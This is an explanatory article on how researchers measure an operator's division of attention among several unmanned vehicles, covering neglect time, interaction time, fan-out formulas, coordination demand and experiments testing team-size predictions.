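# Measuring how an operator divides attention among several unmanned vehicles

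## What does it mean to divide attention among several vehicles, and what can be recorded?

Unmanned vehicles are aircraft, ground robots and boats with nobody on board. Many can follow a route or search an area without anyone steering them, so one operator can look after several at once. The operator sets the goals, keeps watch and steps in when a decision needs a human. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) adopts a definition in which a computer controls the vehicle through its own sensors and motors, while people program it occasionally and receive information from it continually.

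Suppose one operator supervises four search drones over the sea. Each flies without help for a few minutes. Then one finishes its route and needs a new one, a second has photographed something that may be a life raft, and a third is drifting towards closed airspace. The operator scans the group, picks a drone, deals with it, and then returns to scanning or moves straight to the next drone. These decisions all need the operator's eyes, hands and judgement, so the operator mostly makes them one at a time, while the other drones fly on unsupervised or wait.

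Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, describe three semi-autonomous cars following one route through a city. The cars can handle ordinary streets, but the operator has to take over by remote control at traffic circles. Because the operator can fully control only one car at a time, the planner must space the cars so that no two are ever in a circle at the same time. If other traffic can shorten the gaps, this plan fails and the cars have to go through the city one at a time. If the cars can pull over, a car can wait before its circle until the operator is free. Nickerson and Skiena cite an earlier study of remote driving in which the average intervention lasted 161 seconds, and they doubt that anyone could keep monitoring the other vehicles during that time.

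They also describe lighter kinds of attention. An operator may check a vehicle briefly at intervals, perhaps with only partial attention, or keep a slight but constant watch on an overview map that shows every vehicle. "One at a time" is therefore a fair description of how operators give commands but a less accurate one of how they watch.

How many vehicles one person can manage depends on how autonomous they are, on the task and on the means of communication, according to *Teams*, an undated survey page on human-robot interaction. Typically, though, at least two people manage a single unmanned aircraft, one to fly it and one to work its cameras and sensors, according to the same page.

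US federal rules for drones under 55 pounds forbid anyone to pilot more than one at the same time. The ban is in section 107.35 of the eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), and was still in the online version on 10 June 2026. It does not cover air carriers or some holders of exemptions, and the eCFR's *§ 107.205 List of regulations subject to waiver* includes it, so a pilot can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to waive it. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under the proposal, as summarised in Nilsson's (2025) *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a company could not assign a "flight coordinator" more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge requests to fly several drones case by case, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The final rule is due on 7 December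 2026 but was still under federal review on 3 December, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Setting such a limit well depends on evidence about how many drones a person can safely manage, and much of that evidence concerns attention.

### Amount, order, promptness and loss

Attention allocation has several aspects, which a single percentage cannot capture. The most obvious is the share of the session that the operator spends on each vehicle. This share is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because a drone that takes up half the operator's time may be the most important one in the fleet or the one with the worst autopilot.

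The share of time each vehicle receives does not determine the order in which the operator attends to them. Two operators can both divide their time equally among four drones but use different selection strategies, one following a fixed rotation and the other always turning to the drone nearest trouble.

Promptness is how long a vehicle that needs attention waits before the operator gets to it. An operator can give a drone plenty of attention but always get to it late. Pina and colleagues single out waits that occur because the operator has not noticed the need, and they warn that these are hard to separate from waits that occur because the operator is busy with something else. Both kinds delay the drone, but a better alert would shorten only the first.

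The operator also loses time in moving between vehicles. Some of this is switching time, the interval between finishing with one vehicle and selecting the next. The operator loses more time after the selection, while working out what the vehicle was doing and what has changed. In Nickerson and Skiena's model, the operator's attention to a car begins to rise shortly before the car enters the traffic circle, because the operator needs to build a picture of the scene before taking control.

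These all differ from neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its expected performance drops too far. Attention allocation is how the operator responds to that limit.

### Workload and situation awareness are different things

Mental workload and situation awareness are often used as substitutes for attention. Mental workload is how much the tasks demand relative to the operator's capacity, so the same four drones can leave one operator comfortable and another close to the limit. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Pina and colleagues class attention allocation as behaviour, and workload and situation awareness as "precursors" that drive behaviour.

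Separating the three is useful because any one can change while the others stay the same. An operator may look at every drone in turn and still not realize that two of them are on converging paths. An experienced operator may know where a drone is without having looked at it for a minute, because it is flying in a straight line at constant speed. The word "precursor" oversimplifies the causation, since what operators know affects where they look, and where they have just looked affects what they know.

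Researchers have measured operators' workload, trust and situation awareness far more often than how they divide their attention. For a report to the FAA, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*, Adams, Uriarte, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) reviewed about 100 papers on people supervising several vehicles. The most common measures were subjective, above all ratings of perceived workload, trust in the automation and situation awareness. Even an accurate workload score doesn't show which drone went unserved. Pina and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed their own laboratory's experiments on supervisory control. They concluded that they had neglected measures of attention allocation and gathered too many redundant measures of other things.

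### Command logs, gaze and questions

The command log is the easiest record to collect because it needs no extra equipment and doesn't disturb the operator. The control software stores every click, new route and image judgement with the time and, usually, the vehicle it concerned. If the software also stores what each vehicle was doing, an analyst can see when a drone reached the end of its route and how many seconds the operator took to respond. The analyst can then work out the order in which the operator attended to the vehicles, how promptly they responded, and some of the loss from switching between vehicles.

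If an operator checks a drone, finds it in good order and moves on, the log does not record that attention. Pina and colleagues make this point and recommend using records of interface actions for interactive work rather than for supervision. The limitation matters here because operators of several vehicles are supervising them. It also gets worse as vehicles improve, because vehicles that need fewer commands leave fewer entries in a command log. Of the patterns of attention that Nickerson and Skiena draw, a log would record the takeover at the traffic circle but could miss both the periodic check and the constant light watch.

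Gaze recording fills much of that gap. An eye tracker continuously records where the eyes point, including during silent checks. The analyst then assigns each fixation (a short period in which the eye rests on one spot) to an area of interest, such as the map or one drone's video. The method requires equipment and training, and the data are noisy and take a good deal of analysis.

The deeper problem with inferring attention from gaze is that people don't always attend to what they are looking at. Psychologists call attention overt when the eyes move to its object and covert when it shifts without the eyes moving. An operator may notice a status light turn red at the edge of view, or listen for an alarm from one drone while looking at the video from another. An operator may also look at a drone's panel without taking anything in, while still thinking about the last decision. Studies that infer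 attention from gaze assume that longer and more frequent fixations on a display element mean more attention to it. Pina and colleagues list "limited correlation between gaze and thinking" among the method's main limitations, but they still defend its use, arguing that processing information starts with acquiring it, typically by sight.

An operator has to look directly at a small object in a photograph to judge it, because vision is sharp only at the centre of the gaze, but can notice a large, bright or audible signal without looking at it. A gaze record is therefore better evidence that an operator could not have read a detail than that the operator took it in.

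To find out what operators took in, researchers can have them think aloud as they work or explain their choices afterwards. This reveals priorities that neither of the other records contains. However, talking interferes with the task, people forget things before giving later accounts, and some are better than others at putting their thinking into words. Researchers can also pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask where drone 3 is heading. The answer is good evidence of what the operator knows at that moment, but it doesn't reliably show when the operator last attended to drone 3, since a correct reply may rest on a glance two minutes earlier or a sensible guess. Pausing also interrupts the sequence of attention that researchers are trying to observe, and it isn't possible during a real mission.

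### Counting by vehicle, by task or by screen region

Even with a perfect record, the analyst would still have to choose a unit. In a hypothetical ten-minute session, for example, an operator handles three drones using a display that has only a map and an image window.

| Seconds of attention | Planning routes (map) | Judging photographs (image window) | General watching (map) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
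| Drone A | 60 | 120 | – | 180 |
| Drone B | 120 | 0 | – | 120 |
| Drone C | 30 | 30 | – | 60 |
| All three at once | – | – | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 210 | 150 | 240 | 600 |

By screen region, the map takes 75% of the operator's attention. By task, the largest share is general watching, at 40%. By vehicle, drone A leads with 30%, and 40% belongs to no drone in particular. Analysts can treat that 40% differently without saying so, and so report different results for the same behavior. Drone A received three times as much attention as drone C if they leave it out, but less than twice as much if they split it equally among the three drones.

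The unit also tends to depend on what is recorded. A command usually identifies a vehicle, but a fixation is a position on a screen, and if all the drones share one map, that position may not show which drone the operator was looking at. A study based on logs and a study based on gaze can therefore report different "shares of attention" and both be right. It also makes sense to count both visits and time, because ten one-second glances and one ten-second stare add up to the same total time.

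Attention is even harder to count by vehicle when the vehicles cooperate because, as Pina and colleagues point out, a decision about one may require information about another. Adams and colleagues built their analysis around the contrast between independent and cooperating vehicles. In their "loosely coupled" case, one person supervises up to 100 drones, each making its own delivery. In their "tightly coupled" case, up to 11 drones of different types work together to set controlled fires along a ridgeline. Time spent on one delivery drone clearly belongs to that drone, but time spent moving one fire-setting drone out of another's way could be counted toward both or neither.

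### What "predicts performance" can mean

Claims that some measure of attention predicts performance come in three strengths, and authors do not always make clear which they intend.

The weakest is an association within the same session, where operators whose drones waited less also found more targets. This may reflect general skill, which would improve both numbers. It may also be close to true by definition, because a drone that hovers without instructions is not finding anything. A missing association is not conclusive either. Pina and colleagues observe that if attention looks inefficient but the mission goes well, the system may be very robust, though it is more likely that the measures are flawed.

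A forecast is a stronger claim than an association. For example, a researcher measures operators with four drones and predicts, before anyone has tried it, how they will do with eight or with a new display, or how a different group of people will do. *Teams* describes work that estimates how a mixed team will perform from how long vehicles can be left alone and how long they take to serve. Regulators need forecasts more than associations, but the experiments that Adams and colleagues reviewed used only two to twenty vehicles, far fewer than the 100 delivery drones one person might supervise. Most participants held no drone pilot's certificate, and none of the studies was a field study with vehicles flying missions like those that companies have in mind.

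The remaining sense is a warning before a failure. The measure has to come from the last minute or so of the operator's behaviour and change early enough for a person or software to act. A measure can forecast well and still be useless for this. For example, *Teams* accepts fan-out, the number of similar vehicles one operator can supervise effectively, as a guideline for designers but says it cannot trigger automation that takes over when the operator needs relief. A warning also has to be right most of the time, because acting on it has drawbacks. Nickerson and Skiena note the irony that a machine may take control to spare an overloaded human exactly when the situation calls for human judgement.

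## What do neglect time and interaction time measure?

Neglect time is the average time a vehicle can operate without the operator's attention, and interaction time is the average time the operator needs to spend with it on each occasion. The number of vehicles one operator can supervise depends on both, so the usual formulas for team size start from them.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time an operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance drops below a threshold. The researcher chooses the threshold, for example half the vehicle's best rate of progress. The paper defines interaction time as the expected time an operator must spend with a vehicle to bring it to peak performance. This includes the time the operator takes, on returning to the vehicle, to understand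 its situation, decide what to do and give the command.

Neglect time and interaction time both depend on more than the vehicle. For the same ground robot, a clearer map can shorten interaction time, and a more cluttered building can shorten neglect time. Crandall and colleagues therefore measure both times for a given combination of autonomy and interface, on a given task, with a given class of operators.

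### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combined the two times into attention demand, the fraction of the operator's time that one vehicle takes up. Each cycle consists of an interaction (IT) and a period of neglect (NT), so the demand is IT/(IT + NT). The rest is the operator's free time. Fan-out is the inverse of the demand, or NT/IT + 1. While one vehicle runs alone, the operator can fit in NT/IT interactions with others, and the added 1 counts the vehicle left running.

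Suppose an operator interacts with a vehicle for 10 seconds, and the vehicle then performs acceptably for 40 seconds without the operator's attention. If the mission requires a stricter performance threshold, the same vehicle might meet it for only 25 seconds.

| Measure | Formula | NT = 40 s | NT = 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention demand | IT/(IT + NT) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Free time | 1 − demand | 0.80 | 0.71 |
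| Fan-out | NT/IT + 1 | 5 | 3.5 |

A fan-out of 3.5 means that an operator can manage three vehicles with a little time to spare. If the operator steers a vehicle continuously, its neglect time is close to zero and its attention demand is close to 1.

A longer neglect time does not always lower the demand on the operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. Writing the instructions could take so long that the operator ends up with less free time than before.

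Researchers can estimate free time by giving the operator a second task. In *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, Crandall (2003) had four people drive a robot around one floor of a university building while answering arithmetic problems. With plain joystick control, they spent 38% of the time on the arithmetic. When the robot helped steer around obstacles, they spent 57% of the time on it and finished the course faster. Attention demand therefore fell from about 0.62 to 0.43.

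Attention demand is a ratio, so it doesn't show how long each interaction lasts. Suppose one vehicle has an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 40, and another has times of 60 and 240. Each has a demand of 0.2, so their total is well below the limit of 1 for a team in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003). But every interaction with the second vehicle lasts 20 seconds longer than the first can manage alone. The pair therefore fails the stricter condition in the 2005 paper, which requires each vehicle's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to interact with all the others.

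Current estimates have the same problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses a similar ratio, measured on one robot at a time, to estimate an operator's load from ten robots that learn tasks with occasional human help. The operator's estimated utilisation ranges from 8.5% to 30.8%, depending on the task, but according to the paper, these averages don't show how many alerts could occur at once or how long the waiting times could be.

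### Activity time is not neglect time

A vehicle can be working without being neglected. For example, a robot may drive itself down a corridor while the operator watches it all the way because its distance sensor is unreliable. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) therefore defines activity time (AT) as the time a vehicle makes effective progress after a command, until it finishes, gets stuck or receives another command.

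Activity time (AT) is related to interaction time (IT) and neglect time (NT) by AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the fraction of the interaction during which the vehicle is also working. A car is nearly always moving while its driver steers, so O is about 1. Its neglect time is tiny, so its activity time is barely longer than its interaction time. A factory robot does no work during its setup, so O is 0, but it may then run for months.

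Olsen and Wood calculate fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time (AT/IT), which matches the earlier formula only when the vehicle works throughout the interaction. If interaction time is 10 seconds and neglect time is 40, such a vehicle has an activity time of 50 seconds and a fan-out of 5. If the vehicle stands still during the interaction, activity time is 40 seconds and fan-out is 4. The operator can still serve five of these vehicles in rotation, but only four are working at any moment because one is always standing still.

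Olsen and Wood used activity time because their first measurements of neglect time had failed. They had placed a simulated robot at a random spot, given it a random goal and timed how long it ran before arriving or getting stuck. These times were consistently longer than operators left the robots alone in practice. Videotapes showed operators redirecting robots that were heading for dead ends, well before the robots stopped. Operators also set nearer goals than the robots could have handled, because they did not trust them with small obstacles. Activity time reflects these habits and is easy to calculate from a command log, but it measures how long vehicles ran between commands, which can be much shorter than how long they could have run.

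### The curves behind the averages

Crandall and colleagues derive neglect time and interaction time from a pair of curves. One, the neglect curve, plots a vehicle's expected performance against the seconds since the operator turned away. The curve drops almost vertically for a vehicle under joystick control and stays flat for a fully autonomous one, though usually at a lower level than a human driver could reach. For most supervised vehicles, performance declines gradually.

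The interaction curve plots performance against the seconds since the operator turned back to the vehicle. Performance may keep falling briefly while the operator works out what the vehicle is doing. It then climbs and levels off.

Crandall's thesis writes the neglect curve as V<sub>N</sub>(t<sub>off</sub>, c) and the interaction curve as V<sub>S</sub>(t<sub>on</sub>, c, t<sub>N</sub>), where t<sub>off</sub> is the time since the operator left, t<sub>on</sub> is the time since the operator returned, c is the complexity of the surroundings, and t<sub>N</sub> is the length of the preceding neglect. The neglect curve has no t<sub>N</sub> because Crandall assumes each interaction brings the vehicle back to its expected peak, no matter how long the operator was away.

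To get neglect time and interaction time from the curves, the researcher sets a threshold for the lowest acceptable performance. Performance keeps falling during the first seconds of an interaction, so the operator has to return before the neglect curve reaches the threshold. The usable neglect time is therefore a little shorter than the time the curve takes to fall that far. Lowering the threshold lengthens neglect time and may also lengthen interaction time, but it reduces the vehicle's average performance over the whole cycle.

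### Measuring the curves with a secondary task

Operators left to themselves usually return before a vehicle is in serious trouble, so ordinary use reveals only the beginning of the neglect curve. Crandall and colleagues kept them away by force. Forty computer science and engineering students, none of whom had driven the robots before, guided simulated robots through mazes to a series of goals. The experiment compared three kinds of control:

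- With *joystick* control, the operator steered and the robot avoided obstacles.
- With *turn-by-turn* control, the operator told the robot what to do at the next junction.
- With *waypoint* control, the operator placed a series of points on a map and the robot tried to visit them.

Each student used two kinds of control over three ten-minute sessions. Students used the joystick in 15 of the 120 sessions, turn-by-turn commands in 48 and waypoints in 57.

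In the turn-by-turn and waypoint sessions, the operator worked with a robot for as long as seemed necessary and then clicked a "Done" button. The software then locked that robot for a random time, from 5 to 30 seconds under turn-by-turn control and from 10 to 60 seconds under waypoint control. Meanwhile, the operator guided a second robot or, if both were locked, solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems. When the lock expired and the operator was free, the software returned control of the robot. Joystick sessions alternated about ten seconds of driving with one arithmetic problem, because performance dropped sharply as soon as the operator let go of the joystick.

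The software continuously scored each robot's progress along the shortest route to its goal, as a fraction of the progress possible at top speed. A negative score meant that the robot was moving away from its goal. The software also rated the complexity of the surroundings from 0 to 1, based on the number of junctions and amount of clutter it estimated from sensor readings. The two curves show the average score at each moment after a lock or a handover.

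At a complexity of 0.35, joystick robots reached peak performance much sooner than the others but lost it immediately when neglected. After 30 seconds of neglect, waypoint robots were still performing at about 40% of capacity, while joystick and turn-by-turn robots were at or near zero. Keeping average performance at about 0.30 took almost constant attention with the joystick, and much more attention with turn-by-turn commands than with waypoints.

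The curves also showed details that the averages would hide. The performance of waypoint robots kept improving for a few seconds after the operator left, because they had to turn towards the first waypoint before they could make progress. Under turn-by-turn control, robots neglected for 10, 20 and 30 seconds performed almost equally well after four or five seconds of renewed interaction. Crandall took this to mean that operators read the robot's situation from the display instead of relying on memory.

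Crandall and colleagues repeated the method with a real robot in a condemned building. Eight students with driving experience took part, with the video game Tetris as the secondary task. Performance again declined less under neglect with waypoint control, but turn-by-turn control now reached higher performance. The robot could not always locate itself exactly, so it misplaced some waypoints. The method worked outside the simulator, but the two kinds of control did not rank entirely as they had in simulation.

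### How much of interaction time is visible?

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into checking the vehicles and choosing one, recovering the context, solving the problem, and entering the command. A command log records mainly command entry, which in their experience is a minor part of interaction time when there are several vehicles. They concluded that they could not measure interaction time directly, so they measured activity time and fan-out and divided the first by the second. They called the result "interaction effort" to avoid claiming that it was a true time. Interaction effort can be used to compare two interfaces, but it is not independent evidence for the fan-out formula because it is calculated from that formula.

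The secondary-task method captures more of the operator's thinking because the clock runs from the handover to the click on "Done". It leaves out the effort of choosing a vehicle, because the software made that choice, and it includes any time operators spend watching a vehicle after giving the command. Under turn-by-turn control, interactions grew longer in complex mazes even as performance got worse, which Crandall attributes to distrust. The formal definition refers to the time needed to reach peak performance, but the published interaction times are averages of how long operators chose to stay with a vehicle.

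Interaction time can also depend on neglect time, although the formulas treat them as separate inputs. When operators directed a robot with waypoints, interactions averaged about the same length after 20 and 40 seconds of neglect but were much longer after 60 seconds, except in the simplest surroundings. Crandall's explanation is that an operator who returned early often needed only to check that the robot was on course, while after a minute the robot had more often reached its goal and needed a new route.

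### Why the same vehicle can have several neglect times

The designer chooses the threshold, and there may be no obviously correct value. In simple surroundings, the average performance of turn-by-turn robots rose with attention demand up to a demand of about 0.5, then fell. At a demand of 0.3, performance was only slightly below the peak. For the same robot, a designer who wanted peak performance would report a fan-out of about 2, while one who accepted the small loss would report a little over 3.

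A robot's surroundings matter at least as much. At an environmental complexity of 0.2, the expected performance of a neglected turn-by-turn robot fell from 0.6 to 0.15 in 30 seconds. At a complexity of 0.6, it fell from about 0.42 to nearly zero in 12 seconds. When Olsen and Wood reduced the density of obstacles in simulated mazes from 35% to 22%, activity time rose by 68% for robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, but by only 14% for robots that stopped at the first one. A neglect time is therefore of little use without a description of the environment, and environments are difficult to describe. Crandall's complexity score produced odd results in the middle of its range, where performance sometimes improved as the score went up.

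Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A long neglect time is therefore not always a sign of a good vehicle. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of their simplest robot, its activity time fell by 55%.

The operator's decision to return is harder to deal with. Olsen and Goodrich distinguish neglect time measured in advance, with nobody in control, from neglect time measured in actual use, which ends when the operator steps in or performance drops too far. The second is more realistic, but an operator who distrusts the robot will shorten it even if the robot has not changed. Because this measure combines the effects of human and machine, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time in two. Crandall's forced lockouts prevent early returns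 but may distort the measurement in another way, because operators who know they are about to lose access to a robot have a reason to give it more instructions than usual.

The estimates are also less precise than they look when given as a single number of seconds. Crandall recalculated the curves using data from only three people for each kind of control and found that they usually stayed within 0.2 of the curves from the full study. The general trends were still visible, but where peak performance is only about 0.6, an error of 0.2 could shift the time at which a curve crosses the threshold by many seconds.

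### When vehicles have to cooperate

All these formulas assume that the vehicles are independent. Crandall and colleagues call vehicles independent if none can do another's job and none affects another's performance. Their test of the model shows what can happen when these conditions don't hold. They used results from 13 people to produce curves for turn-by-turn robots and for robots that found their own way to a marker on the map. From these curves they predicted how quickly an operator with three robots would collect nine goals, for each of the four possible mixes of the two types. They then tested the predictions on a second group, of 24 people according to the 2005 paper and 23 according to the 2003 one.

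The predictions were close in simple mazes, and the predicted ranking of the four mixes nearly matched the observed one. This is modest support, though, because each combination of team and maze had only 9 to 15 trials. In complex mazes, teams made up mostly of turn-by-turn robots finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so operators spread the robots out and moved one only when a goal appeared nearby. The model treated these ignored robots as failing when they were waiting in useful places.

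The link between vehicles saved the operator work in that test, but more often it adds work. When two robots push a box, for example, one may have to stop because the other has fallen behind, and the operator then has to return to a robot that could have kept working on its own. Wang, Wang and Lewis (2008), in *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots*, extended the model to cover such cases by dividing each vehicle's neglect time into occupied time, which the operator spends controlling other vehicles to keep them in step with this one, and free time. Coordination demand is total occupied time divided by total neglect time, so it runs from 0 for independent vehicles to 1 when the operator has no free time.

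If the vehicle with an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 40 seconds has a partner that needs 16 of those 40 seconds, the vehicle's coordination demand is 16/40, or 0.4. The vehicle and the coordination it requires then take up 26 of every 50 seconds, or 0.52 of the operator's time, compared with 0.2 under the original formula. Adding these figures across a team would count some time twice, because one vehicle's occupied time is also its partner's interaction time.

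In a box-pushing experiment, 14 people controlled two simulated robots and worked on a matching task whenever they could. When they steered both robots by hand, none of them did any of the matching task, which put coordination demand at 1. Waypoint control gave them some free time, and with it a mismatched pair of robots took more of their attention overall than an identical pair (p = 0.045). These results fit the theory, although steering both robots by hand was almost certain to produce the maximum coordination demand.

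The search-and-rescue experiment was a harder test. Nineteen operators each controlled three "explorers", which could map a building but had no cameras, and three "inspectors", which had cameras but could not map. Operators could mark a victim's position only in an area that an explorer had mapped. The explorers' scanners reached 20 metres in one condition and 5 metres in another. In a third condition, the scanners also reached 5 metres, but each explorer automatically followed an inspector.

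Automatic following greatly reduced the inspectors' coordination demand (p < 0.001), but the evidence for a rise in victims found was weaker (p = 0.07), and the area explored did not change. The longer scanner range increased the explorers' coordination demand, yet operators found more victims with it. The researchers expected coordination demand to correlate with the number of victims found, but saw no such correlation. They suggest that choosing where to search mattered more, and coordination demand does not measure that choice.

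Whether the longer scanner range looked more demanding also depended on the unit of measurement. With the longer range, operators spent more total time controlling robots, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), but they turned to the explorers less often. They seem to have planned longer routes in fewer visits.

A low score can also be misleading, because it may mean either that the robots need little coordination or that the operator has stopped coordinating them. One operator's coordination demand was only 0.185 for the explorers and 0.06 for the inspectors because that operator had ignored some of the six robots.

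## Do these times predict how many vehicles one person can supervise?

To test a fan-out formula, researchers need another way to measure how many vehicles an operator can supervise. Olsen and Wood considered giving operators larger and larger teams until the results stopped improving, a point they called the fan-out plateau. This would take a long time, because every plausible team size needs many runs and a realistic mission lasts from 20 minutes to several hours. To save time, they instead gave the operator many more robots than anyone could reasonably handle and counted how many were active on average.

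Researchers use "fan-out" for both the plateau, which is the largest team worth having, and the average, which is the number of vehicles one person keeps running. This is partly why they later disagreed about whether the formulas' estimates are too high or too low.

### The robot races

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with three types of simulated robot, which searched mazes for ten targets. Simple robots headed straight for a goal and stopped at the first obstacle. Bounce robots deflected off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. Plan robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles. Operators controlled all three types by dragging a goal marker for each robot. If the formula was right, smarter robots would have longer activity times and proportionally higher fan-outs. Interaction effort, which is activity time divided by fan-out, would stay the same because the interface was the same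 for all three.

The early trials gave low fan-outs for reasons that had little to do with the robots. When all the robots started in one corner, the unexplored area near them was too small to keep many of them busy at once. Some of the paid students also didn't seriously try to finish quickly. Olsen and Wood therefore spread the robots around the edge of the maze and organised races, in which eight people in one room competed for cash prizes. Fan-out was much higher in the races, so it evidently depends on how much work is available and how hard the operator is trying, as well as on the robots and the interface.

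In the two main races, each operator had 18 robots:

| Obstacle density | Robot type | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out varied more than threefold between robot types in the denser mazes and almost fivefold in the sparser ones. Interaction effort did not differ significantly between robot types in either kind of maze, as the formula predicts. But it was 26% higher for bounce robots than for plan robots in the sparser mazes, and with only eight people, a real difference could easily have gone undetected in the races.

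That is about as large as the effect of a deliberately worse interface. In another race, Olsen and Wood lowered the screen resolution so that operators had to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose by about 25% for bounce and plan robots and by 46% for simple ones. The simple robots now differed significantly from the other two types, which contradicts the formula. Fan-out for the simple robots had dropped to 1.12, and operators spent nearly all their time entering commands for a single robot.

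When bounce robots moved five times as fast, their fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood think operators with fewer active robots spent less time monitoring them and recalling what each was doing. If so, interaction time depends partly on fan-out.

Even a constant interaction effort wouldn't show whether an operator would achieve more with eight robots than with six, because interaction effort is just the average interval between commands. It is calculated by dividing the average activity period by the average number of active robots. Every activity period begins with a command, so the average activity period is the sum of all activity periods divided by the number of commands. The average number of active robots is the same sum divided by the length of the race. Dividing the first average by the second leaves the length of the race divided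 by the number of commands. Judging by the races, people using the same interface give commands at a fairly steady pace, whichever robots they have.

### Missions with two to eight robots

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) looked for the best team size directly. Twelve people each completed six eight-minute missions. The first four used 2, 4, 6 and 8 simulated robots, in an order that varied between people, and the last two repeated the first two team sizes.

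The operator sent the robots into an unmapped maze to fetch objects. Picking up an object required human help, which the researchers simulated by asking the operator to find a city on a map of the United States. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robot still inside. The score was the number of objects brought out minus the number of robots lost. Warnings appeared on the display when a robot had reached its goal, found its object or needed to leave.

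Operators collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, and then the number levelled off. They collected significantly fewer with two robots than with any larger team, but the difference between four and six was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two. The larger teams fetched more objects from deep in the maze, so this figure understates their extra work. But operators lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four (p = 0.033). They misjudged the robots' speed, took longer than expected to find a city, or sent too many robots in near the end.

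From both results, Crandall and Cummings put the best team size between four and six robots. They point out that the best size depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. Under their scoring rule, a lost robot cancelled out just one object. If each robot had been worth ten objects, the extra losses would have favoured a smaller team.

Interaction time hardly changed with team size, averaging 2.34 seconds less with eight robots than with two. Crandall and Cummings measured neglect time from when the operator finished with a robot until the robot reached its goal or the operator returned to it. This time rose steeply as the team grew (p < 0.001), although the robots were no more capable.

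They give two reasons for the rise in neglect time. With only a few robots, operators had time to micromanage, changing a robot's goal or route whenever it seemed to behave erratically. Each intervention ended a period of neglect early. With more robots, operators concentrated on the overall plan and often left each robot alone until it arrived. Larger teams also sent robots to more distant objects, so their journeys took longer. Neglect time measured this way therefore depends partly on team size, which is what researchers want to predict from it.

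### Four ways to estimate fan-out

Crandall and Cummings then tested whether measurements from one team size could predict the best size. They applied four methods to the data from each team size. They judged a method accurate if it put the best size between four and six, and consistent if it gave the same estimate from every team size's data.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Reasonable only with data from eight robots, which gave about 4 | Poor: estimates rose with team size |
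| NT/IT + 1 | In the right range only with data from six or eight robots | Poor: estimates rose almost linearly with team size |
| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Too low | Fairly good |
| Predicted performance at each team size | Usually too low, but perhaps closest on average | Fair: 3 with data from two, four or eight robots, 5 with data from six |

Olsen and Wood's method assumes that operators have more robots than they can use. It uses the average number of active robots, which can't exceed the number on the team, so data from two robots could never give an estimate above two. The original formula, NT/IT + 1, has no such ceiling, but its estimates rose because neglect time rose. Both methods gave reasonable answers only when the team was already at least the best size, so they are less useful to a designer who has tested two vehicles and wants to know whether to buy six.

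Another version of the formula adds wait time (WT), the time a vehicle spends in a degraded state because the operator has not yet served it. A hypothetical example shows why this made the estimates more consistent. Suppose interaction time is always 10 seconds. In a small team, neglect time is 20 seconds and no vehicle waits, so both formulas give 3. In a larger team, neglect time is 60 seconds and wait time is 20 seconds. The original formula now gives 60/10 + 1 = 7, but the version with wait time still gives 60/(10 + 20) + 1 = 3.

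Crandall and Cummings cite this consistency as a reason to include a measure of how operators allocate their attention, but it doesn't explain why the estimates were too low. One possible reason is that the formula counts a vehicle's wait as time taken from the operator, even though the operator is often serving another vehicle during that wait.

The last method in the table, from Crandall and colleagues, uses a vehicle's average performance during interaction and neglect to predict the score for each team size, then picks the size with the highest score. The predicted scores followed the general trend of the real ones, especially with data from six robots. But the method assumes that performance levels off after its peak, whereas the real scores seemed to fall beyond six robots. It also predicted the peak at too small a team size, which Crandall and Cummings attribute to its use of averages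 instead of complete distributions.

### Simulating the whole range of behaviour

Crandall and Cummings built a simulation to avoid relying on averages. Its four parts modelled how robots performed with the operator's attention, how they performed without it, which robot the operator chose next and how long that choice took. Each part reproduced the variation in the data from one team size. They then ran the simulation for all four team sizes and averaged 10,000 runs for each prediction.

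The simulation reproduced the sessions that supplied its data reasonably well. For example, using data from two-robot teams, it predicted the number of objects those teams collected to within the standard error of the actual mean. This is a useful check on the simulation, but it isn't a forecast. For other team sizes, the predictions followed the observed trend but slightly underestimated the number of objects collected and slightly overestimated the number of robots lost. They became less accurate as the difference grew between the team size that supplied the data and the one being simulated, and predictions from two-robot data were particularly poor.

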